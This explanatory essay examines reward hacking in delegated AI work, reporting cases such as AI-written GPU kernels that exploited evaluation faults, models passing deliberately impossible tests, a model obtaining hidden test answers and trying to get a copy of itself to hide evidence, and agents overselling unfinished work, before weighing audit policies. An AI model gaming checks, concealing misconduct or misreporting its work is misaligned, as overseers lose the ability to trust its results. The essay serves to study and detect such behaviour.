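In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). The company claimed that these kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) mentions a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels.

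By 24 February Sakana had apologised and was revising its results. It admitted that its system had found a fault in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases. Sakana had already caught the system reusing PyTorch's results and thrown out those runs, but the remaining results were still unsound. The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times that passed the checks of KernelBench, a standard test of kernel writing.

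A GPU can only calculate and move data so fast, so anyone can work out a plausibility limit for a kernel, as Bernard and Boyle did for Madoff's strategy. The shortest possible running time is

max(operations / peak calculation speed, bytes moved / peak memory speed).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates the minimum time needed to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The larger figure is the limit, and a kernel that appears to finish sooner has probably not done the work. The lab adds that even a time very close to the limit deserves a closer look, because the calculation assumes perfect efficiency.

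The limit applies to the running time, not the speed-up, which also depends on how slow the original program was. Sakana claimed a 57-fold speed-up for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. Multiplying by such a matrix only rescales the other matrix's rows. At the size in Stanford's example, that takes about 17 million multiplications instead of 137 billion operations. If the original program multiplies all the zeros, a legitimate kernel could easily be dozens of times faster.

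This shortcut can even run faster than a carelessly calculated minimum time. Rescaling the rows means reading one matrix and writing another, which could take as little as 0.02 milliseconds on the same GPU, about a seventh of the supposed minimum for matrices of that size.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), at the chip maker NVIDIA, calculated a lower limit on the running time for each of the 235 kernel-writing problems in *SOL-ExecBench*. They acknowledge a similar weakness in these limits, which depend on the size of the data and not on its values. If a kernel finishes faster than its limit, they review both, since either could be wrong.

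They also found almost no relation between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and how close it came to the limit (a correlation of 0.10). Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch and still took more than ten times the minimum time. A large speed-up is therefore a poor guide to whether a result is physically possible.

Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total) for reward hacking. They caught these with checks on the running programs and an AI review of the code, not with the hardware limit, which detects only running times shorter than the hardware allows. The most common offence, in 6.4% of submissions, was calculating at a lower precision than the problem required. That might halve the running time of a slow kernel and still leave it far above the hardware's minimum.

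*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses the limit as a strict check on running time and gives it to an AI reviewer as a guide to how much work the kernel should be doing. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the researchers noticed absurd reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times in some early runs that had not produced a better kernel. They then added rules against such behaviour to every agent's instructions.

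### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong and colleagues built tasks that an honest programmer could not pass. They had an AI model alter the tests for existing programming problems so that the tests contradicted the written descriptions. In one version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the other, two tests contradict each other, for example by requiring the same calculation to give both 4 and 5.

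Under the strictest instructions, the models were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An honest model should therefore fail, so P(pass | honest) in Bayes' rule is close to zero and a single pass is very strong evidence of a shortcut.

The tasks came from two sources: 349 from real software projects and 103 that each asked for a single function. For the software projects, the researchers confirmed that the original human solution failed the altered tests, and that leaving the code unchanged failed them too. This also rules out simple memorisation as an explanation for a pass, because a model that remembered the published solution would fail. The researchers could not check the single-function tasks in the same way because they had no standard solutions for them.

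The results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, depended heavily on the task and the instructions.

| Task | Altered tests | Instructions | GPT-5 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software project | One wrong answer | Strict | 76% |
| Software project | Contradictory | Looser | 66% |
| Software project | Contradictory | Strict | 54% |
| Software project | Contradictory | Strict, with a way to hand the task to a human | 9% |
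| Single function | Contradictory | Loose | 92% |
| Single function | Contradictory | Strict | 1% |
| Single function | One wrong answer | Strict | 2.9% |

The option to hand over the task also reduced the cheating rate for another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, though it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks but prevented only some kinds of cheating.

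The high rates under loose instructions are harder to interpret. Under the loosest instructions, the model was supposed to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so it had to disobey one instruction or the other. The strict instructions removed that excuse, so the 54% and 76% are better evidence of cheating. Even then, a pass shows only that the program violated the description, which might happen because the model misunderstood the task.

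*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* objects that artificial tasks of this kind measure whether models can exploit a bad specification, which may be the wrong thing to measure. Zhong and colleagues partly answer this objection. They used AI monitors to read records of successful runs on the original tasks, which had honest solutions, then examined some of the flagged runs themselves and found that most involved cheating. This confirms that models also cheat when they could succeed honestly, but it doesn't show how often.

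### Reading the runs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by a *50% time horizon*. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working.

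In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In some runs, Sol had obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

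| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

How the tester counts cheating can determine whether a model falls below, on or above the 50% line. Suppose a model attempts six long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on two and fails two. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success.

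Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The resulting interval ranges from less than two working days to more than five working years.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

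METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. Concealment is a realistic possibility, since the incidents OpenAI shared included the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

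Reading the records also misses a good deal of cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on single-function tasks, but only 42% to 65% on software projects. One model explained a wrong change as necessary for compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted this explanation. The monitors were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

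### Audits of the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model has to fix a fault without seeing the tests, and it succeeds only if its fix passes all of them. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024. In February 2026, the company announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on it.

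OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that the problem description never mentioned, so both kinds could reject correct work.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, are faulty. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. This limit is approximate because a model might sometimes guess a requirement that the description left out, and because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

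GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then questioned three models from different companies, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. A model that recalls a memorised answer from its training has broken no rule, but its score is higher than it would be on new problems. OpenAI did not establish how much of any model's score came from memory.

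OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that set too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. In the review that relied mainly on AI agents, this was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks. Another 23% had other faults, most of which should have made the tasks harder to pass honestly. A model that failed every task in that 23% could score at most about 77%. The best score was higher, so the model that achieved it must have passed several of them. It may have guessed the missing requirements or memorised the answers, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

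### Comparison with later outcomes

People can also wait to see whether good results lead to anything useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared their output. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work alone.

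| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. The gap is not evidence of cheating, because it could appear even if all the code were excellent. For example, if writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the time for a release falls by about 21% and the number of releases rises by about 27%.

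The study measures quality only indirectly, so it cannot show that the code was excellent either. New apps became more common on three of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

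A gap between two measures is better evidence of reward hacking if both are supposed to measure the same thing. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares the easy-to-run measure an agent is trying to improve with its performance on real tasks it cannot see. If the first improves and the second does not, limits on human review cannot explain the gap.

### Surprising results that held up

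*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) retested AI-written kernels under stricter conditions and found that most were slightly slower than PyTorch, but 453 were still faster. Two AI models then checked the code of those 453 for cheating, and both flagged the same six. A human review cleared two of the six, which were written for data of one particular size. This is standard practice in kernel writing, though it can look like tailoring a program to the test. Four kernels remained under suspicion, but both AI models could have missed the same tricks in others.

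Many of the real gains came from *fusion*, which combines several operations into one kernel. Suppose a program applies five simple operations in turn to a large array. If each operation reads the array from memory and writes it back, the program moves the data ten times. A fused kernel reads the array once, does all five operations and writes the result once. If moving the data takes nearly all the time, the fused kernel is about five times as fast, and it gives the same answer.

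*Agentic Kernel Optimization* also reports much larger gains that it presents as genuine. For one group of very small inputs, its kernels were 125 to 148 times as fast as the baseline. These figures are higher than Sakana's original claim, and no human reviewed the code, so their credibility depends on the quality of the paper's correctness checks. An independent team could determine whether the gains are real by running the kernels on new inputs and comparing the times with the hardware limit.

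Lin and colleagues' results also include real progress. For each problem, they selected the fastest kernel that had passed all their checks. These kernels had a median score of 0.732 on a scale where matching PyTorch scores 0.5 and reaching the hardware limit scores 1. Under the scoring formula, a kernel with that score has closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit, which is a large gain but still within what the hardware can do.

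Mathematical results can be checked much more completely with machine-checked proofs. The author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, separate program confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof covers every case in the theorem, while tests of a kernel cover only the inputs that someone tried. The check is equally reliable if the result seemed implausible or the author has a record of cheating. People still have to confirm that the proof adds no hidden assumptions and that the formal statement means what they think it means, since the program would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

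### Cases that nobody looked for

These cases do not show how common reward hacking is in ordinary delegated work. Researchers found them because they had the code, the records of the runs, or enough time to build special tests. Someone who asks an AI system for a program and gets one that seems to work usually has no reason to look further. Almost all the cases also come from programming, where automatic scores are common and other people can rerun the work.

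The published rates measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. GPT-5's 76% comes from tasks on which every success was a violation, while Lin and colleagues' 14.5% is the share of submissions on solvable problems in which they caught cheating. Each figure also depends on how thoroughly people looked for cheating. If one in five successful runs involves cheating, and a monitor catches half of those runs with no false alarms, it will flag 10% of successes, and about 11% of the runs it passes will still involve cheating.

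Surprising results that turn out to be real may be missing for a different reason. Researchers can publish a finding that a kernel's speed came from cheating, but if they check a fast kernel and find nothing wrong, they may start using it without publishing the check.

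## Should excellent results trigger scrutiny of delegated AI work?

The argument for checking excellent AI work has four premises:

1. A person who delegates work to an AI system sees mainly the results it reports.
2. Faulty or gamed work can report results as good as those of sound work, or better.
3. Unusually good or uniform results therefore make a fault more probable.
4. A check costs less than the loss it may prevent.

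If all four are true, people should check AI work when its results are unusually good. Gamed work here means the product of reward hacking. Applying Madoff's case to AI in this way is an inference. At least one writer on AI safety has used Madoff to make a different point, that a long run of good results may end when conditions change.

### What the person who delegates can see

Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that AI systems often oversell their work. Its author has seen them play down problems and claim to have finished when they plainly had not, mostly on larger or harder tasks. The essay draws on one researcher's experience and gives no error rate. *Clarus* (2026), which proposes a network of AI research agents, also does not accept an agent's own report or finished product as sufficient evidence that it did the work.

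But people who use AI agents can often read the commands an agent ran and the files it changed, whereas Madoff's clients had no access to the 17th floor. Most users don't read these records, because they delegate to save time and reading everything would use up much of the time saved.

Faulty work can also win approval without anything resembling a lie. *AI Deception* (2023) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers used human approval to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The reviewers watched from one camera angle, and the system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. The reviewers approved, although the hand had never touched the ball.

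### When a top score is evidence of a fault

A top score makes it more likely that work was gamed only if gamed work gets top scores more often than sound work does. Suppose an AI system games 30 of 1,000 tasks, and 27 of those 30 (90%) get the top score.

| | If 20% of sound tasks score at the top | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed tasks at the top | 27 | 27 |
| Sound tasks at the top | 194 | 776 |
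| Chance that a top score is gamed | 12.2% | 3.4% |
| Chance that a lower score is gamed | 0.4% | 1.5% |

A top score raises the chance that a task was gamed from the base rate of 3% to about 12% when few sound tasks reach the top, but only to 3.4% when most do. If more than 90% of sound tasks scored at the top, a top score would be slight evidence that the work was sound.

With the 20% figure, a reviewer who checks every top score makes about 8 checks for each gamed task he finds. With the 80% figure he makes about 30, only slightly fewer than the 33 he would need if he chose tasks at random.

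Excellent results can quickly become less useful as a trigger for scrutiny. Judging by the best scores on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, a pass went from unusual to normal in eight months.

Reviewers can keep some of the trigger's value by accounting for task difficulty. Suppose sound work gets the top score on 5% of hard tasks and 95% of easy ones, and the other figures stay the same. The chance that a top score came from gaming is then 36% on a hard task and 2.8% on an easy one.

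Uniform results should also be compared with the system's usual success rate. If tasks are independent, a system that normally succeeds on 90% of them will complete all 50 tasks in a batch about once in 200 batches, so a perfect batch deserves a closer look. A system that normally succeeds on 99% will complete all 50 about 61% of the time.

### Retests in Chicago classrooms

An experiment in Chicago's public schools tested whether investigators could tell honest excellence from cheating. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) estimated that staff cheated on standardised tests in 3% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, for example by changing pupils' answers. They looked for unusually large score gains and suspicious patterns, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils.

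In spring 2002 the district retested 117 classrooms, most of them suspected of cheating. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and closely guarded the answer sheets. For scale, a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Classrooms | Average change in reading score on the retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 |
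| Suspicious answers without unusually large gains | −8.8 |
| Named in anonymous tips | −6.8 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | −2.3 |
| Large gains and normal answers | slight rise |

The classes with large gains and normal answers had apparently earned their results. Before the experiment, the district had chosen classes to retest by the size of their gains alone. That rule could not distinguish good teachers from cheats, and it would tend to miss classes with suspicious answers and ordinary gains, where cheating had apparently hidden poor teaching.

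The maths results were less clear. Both groups with suspicious answers lost more than 10 points, but the classes that also had large gains still showed above-average progress on the retest. Jacob and Levitt think this is probably because a screen based partly on large gains picks up some classes whose gains were real, so its false alarms fall mostly on successful classes.

The best results in any group are usually due partly to luck, so they tend to fall on a second attempt even when they are honest. The classes with large gains and normal answers showed how much of a fall to expect. Anyone who reruns an AI system's best work needs a similar comparison group.

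For AI-written code, the equivalent of suspicious answers might be an edited test file or a program that recognises the test's inputs. A top score with either sign is much stronger evidence of gaming than the score alone.

### What a check costs

A check is worth making if it costs less than the probability of a fault multiplied by the loss the check would prevent. If a check always finds gaming and prevents the whole loss, it is worth making when it costs less than the probability of gaming multiplied by that loss.

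| | If 20% of sound tasks score at the top | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a top score pays if the loss exceeds | 8 times the cost | 30 times the cost |
| Checking a lower score pays if the loss exceeds | 260 times the cost | 66 times the cost |

If the possible loss lies between the two figures in a column, the reviewer should check only work with top scores. If the loss is smaller than both figures, he should check nothing, and if it is larger than both, he should check everything. As honest work earns top scores more often, the score affects fewer of these decisions.

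False alarms also cost money, as the SEC's Aberrational Performance Inquiry showed. The SEC could easily screen many funds. The Reformed Broker's *The Aberrational Performance Taskforce* (2011) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the agency's computer system analysed monthly returns from thousands of hedge funds. But following up a flag could take years. In March 2018, more than five years after the SEC charged Yorkville, a judge granted part of the firm's request to decide the case without a trial. The SEC's *Parties Stipulate to Dismiss Remaining Claims* (2018) records that the two sides then agreed to dismiss the remaining claims permanently.

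The SEC lost nearly all its claims against Yorkville Advisors, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Asset Valuation Claims Rejected on Summary Judgment*. The court essentially held that the agency either had no evidence for them or had misinterpreted the evidence, according to the same website's *SEC, Yorkville Advisors Stipulate To Dismissal of Action Against Adviser*. Yorkville's returns had been a reason to investigate, but even a full investigation did not produce proof.

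A false alarm about AI work usually only delays the work and takes some of a reviewer's time. The premise about false alarms is therefore easier to satisfy for AI than for hedge funds, provided that reviewers check flagged work instead of simply rejecting it.

### Results kept below the trigger

A known trigger for scrutiny is easy to avoid. If reviewers check only scores above 95, gamed work that scores 94 goes unchecked. A trigger based on high average returns would also have missed Madoff. An AI system can learn to stay below the threshold without planning to. If developers penalise gaming during training only when the score prompts a check, the training will favour gaming that produces moderately good scores.

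Even so, the trigger limits how exaggerated a false result can be. Economists who study auditing also offer a reason to check high claims that applies no matter how many are currently false.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) models someone who collects payments from people whose wealth he can verify only by a costly audit. Under an efficient scheme, he audits people less often the more wealth they report, because they gain by claiming to be poor. In delegated work, people usually gain by claiming to have done well, so the same reasoning suggests checking better results more often. If nobody checked good results, false claims of success would become more common.

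In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study a principal dividing something among agents who each want as much of it as possible. The principal can audit only some of the agents. The best scheme combines random audits aimed at particular reports with changes in how much each agent receives.

These models assume that agents respond to the auditing rule. An AI system responds only if developers use the results of checks in training, or if it can recognise when a check is likely. Otherwise, checking top scores can find faults but not deter them.

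### The fear of penalising success

Cynthia Harrington, a financial analyst and fraud examiner, objected that the SEC's inquiry seemed to punish the success that hedge funds sell. In *What's an Honest Hedge Fund Manager to do*, she asks how managers can achieve "Goldilocks alpha", meaning enough outperformance to attract investors without attracting investigators.

If an AI developer treated every top score as a failure, training would favour mediocre work. The developer can avoid this by giving extra credit to excellent work that passes a check.

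*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) analyses how bonuses for good work affect the number of inspections. Someone delegating work can save money by inspecting less often and paying a proportionally larger bonus when inspected work is good. For example, they could inspect 10% of tasks and pay a bonus of 100, or inspect 1% and pay 1,000. The expected bonus for good work is 10 per task either way, but the second plan needs a tenth as many inspections.

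Taken to its limit, this reasoning would lead to almost no inspections and enormous bonuses, which the researchers call a paradox. Real budgets are limited, and very rare inspections would reveal little about how often the work is gamed.

### Reviewers who cannot judge the work

Reviewers may not understand a long program or a technical analysis well enough to find its faults. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of sound work and 90% of gamed work. If work with a top score has a 12.2% chance of being gamed, the reviewer's approval lowers that chance only to 11.6%.

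People can use another AI system to help check the work, but they then have to check that system too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners wanted to know whether their auditing agents used current attack methods, whether the suggested tests were becoming repetitive and how reliably the agents detected failures. The paper recommends recording which versions of the agents and prompts each audit used, and regularly evaluating both. It also cites earlier work in which AI evaluators had some of the same limitations as the models they judged.

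Sometimes a reviewer can test a result without understanding how the system produced it. The staff in Chicago did not have to assess anyone's teaching, because they could repeat the test under secure conditions. Someone who cannot follow an AI-written program can still run it on new inputs. If no such test exists, flagging excellent results only produces a list of work that nobody can assess. Whoever delegated the task may then have to divide it into parts they can check, or do it another way.

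### Four policies compared

The next table shows four policies applied to the same 1,000 tasks, again on the assumption that a check always finds gaming. The other assumptions are that 10 gamed results and about 10 sound ones exceed a plausibility limit, perhaps because the limit is wrong for some tasks, and that 100 tasks are high-stakes, 3 of which are gamed.

| Policy | Checks | Gamed tasks found if 20% of sound tasks score at the top | Found if 80% do |
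|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a sample of the top scores | 200 | 24 | 7 |
| Audit tasks at random | 200 | 6 | 6 |
| Check results beyond a plausibility limit | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Independently verify all high-stakes work | 100 | 3 | 3 |

Auditing top scores works well while excellent results are rare, but it is hardly better than random auditing once they become common. Auditing only results that exceed a plausibility limit requires few checks, but it misses gaming that stays within the limit, and for many tasks nobody can calculate one.

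Verifying high-stakes work finds the fewest gamed tasks, but those tasks may matter most. If a fault in a high-stakes task causes 100 times as much loss as a fault in another task, this policy prevents about 92% of the total loss. *Clarus* similarly argues for matching checks to risk. For low-risk intermediate work, it may be enough to confirm that the agent completed the task and that its evidence is traceable.

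Random audits also measure how common gaming is. If a reviewer checks 200 random tasks and finds 6 gamed ones, the true rate is probably between 1% and 6%. Checking only top scores would not measure the rate among lower ones. Random checks can catch a gamed task whatever its score, and they can uncover faults that nobody thought to look for.

Random checks alone can be weak enforcement. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at some factories. They assigned the extra visits at random, and compliance improved only slightly. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted. Imperfect targeting can therefore still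 be useful, but this regulator targeted factories it expected to be dirty rather than those with unusually good reports.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who has time to inspect only 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and detects a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is therefore 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and 1 − 0.68³, or 68.6%, over three.

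The researchers conclude that better detection or targeting matters more than additional auditors. But in their formula, inspecting 25% more controls helps exactly as much as detecting 25% more of the faults, so the conclusion depends on automated checks being cheap. The three-audit figure also assumes that an auditor who misses a fault once may catch it the next time. If his method always misses a fifth of faults, the figure falls to 63%.

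Auditors also need a reason to keep looking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" that produces answers and an "auditor" that decides whether to check them. In the model's equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and

share of sound answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm),

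share of answers audited = solver's gain from a bad answer / (solver's reward − solver's penalty).

The solver's penalty is a negative number, so a heavier penalty makes the last denominator larger. Suppose a catch earns the auditor 10, an audit costs 1 and a false alarm costs 5. The share of sound answers is then 9/15, or 60%. If the solver gains 1 from a bad answer and the difference between its reward and penalty is 5, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling that difference halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of sound answers at 60%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 20 increases that share to 76%.

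The equilibrium is not stable, so Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards as training proceeds. In an experiment with a fairly small coding model, their method reduced hallucinations by as much as 52%. The result may not hold for larger models.

The model also suggests that excellent results can be dangerous, because an auditor who almost always finds sound work has less reason to keep checking. One remedy is to set the checking rate in advance. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* gives the example of an organisation that commits to inspecting a random 10% of the code modules that pass its first evaluation.

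For most delegated work, it would be sensible to verify all work in which a fault would be very damaging, check results against plausibility limits wherever someone can calculate them, and divide the remaining checks between surprisingly good results and a random sample. The share of checks given to surprisingly good results should shrink as honest work improves, unless the threat of checks is still deterring gaming.

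### Where the comparison with Madoff fails

Madoff's investigators had to find evidence of past trades, but auditors of an AI system can often create new evidence by running the system again on the same task or a slightly different one. They can also record what it does each time. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes estimating how an AI agent would perform by combining existing operational records, perhaps from an older version or from human workers, with a limited number of new trials chosen for the audit.

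If the scoring program is faulty, the same gamed solution will pass every time the run is repeated. The records are independent evidence only if the system could not alter them. A system that recognises the new trials as tests may behave differently during them.

Copies of an AI model also share faults. Suppose each of three copies gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 0.1% of tasks. If half of each copy's errors came from a shared fault, all three would be wrong on at least 5%. Their agreement could mislead a reviewer, as unanimous witnesses can when a line-up is biased. One check proposed in *Clarus* is to compare several outputs for the same task, and shared faults weaken that check.

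*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) addresses this problem by grading an auditor's independence, based partly on whether the auditor and the audited system belong to the same model family and on who pays for and controls each of them. The protocol also grades the records behind the audit and rates the evidence as a whole by the weakest record the conclusion depends on. By that standard, the SEC's 1992 check of Madoff would have received a low grade because it relied on a clearing statement he supplied. The protocol requires a named person, rather than an AI system, to sign the final opinion.

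Madoff knew that his trades were fictitious, but AI work can be faulty or gamed without intent to deceive. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative forum post from 2026, observes that current models often engage in reward hacking but that this does not look like scheming for power. A reviewer can therefore reject a result without establishing a motive.

Intent can still affect what happens after a check. *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions* examined random audits of more than 17,000 tax returns filed by self-employed people. The audits improved later compliance among those who had made honest mistakes, but not among deliberate evaders. An audit usually has no effect on an AI model's later behavior unless someone changes the model's instructions or training, but a developer who does so can correct the same mistake in every copy.

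Clearing organisations and exchanges keep records of share trades, but many AI tasks have no equivalent record. If an AI system summarises a company's internal emails, a reviewer can compare the summary with the emails. If it recommends a business strategy or predicts the effects of a new policy, the reviewer may have nothing to check its answer against until much later, if ever.
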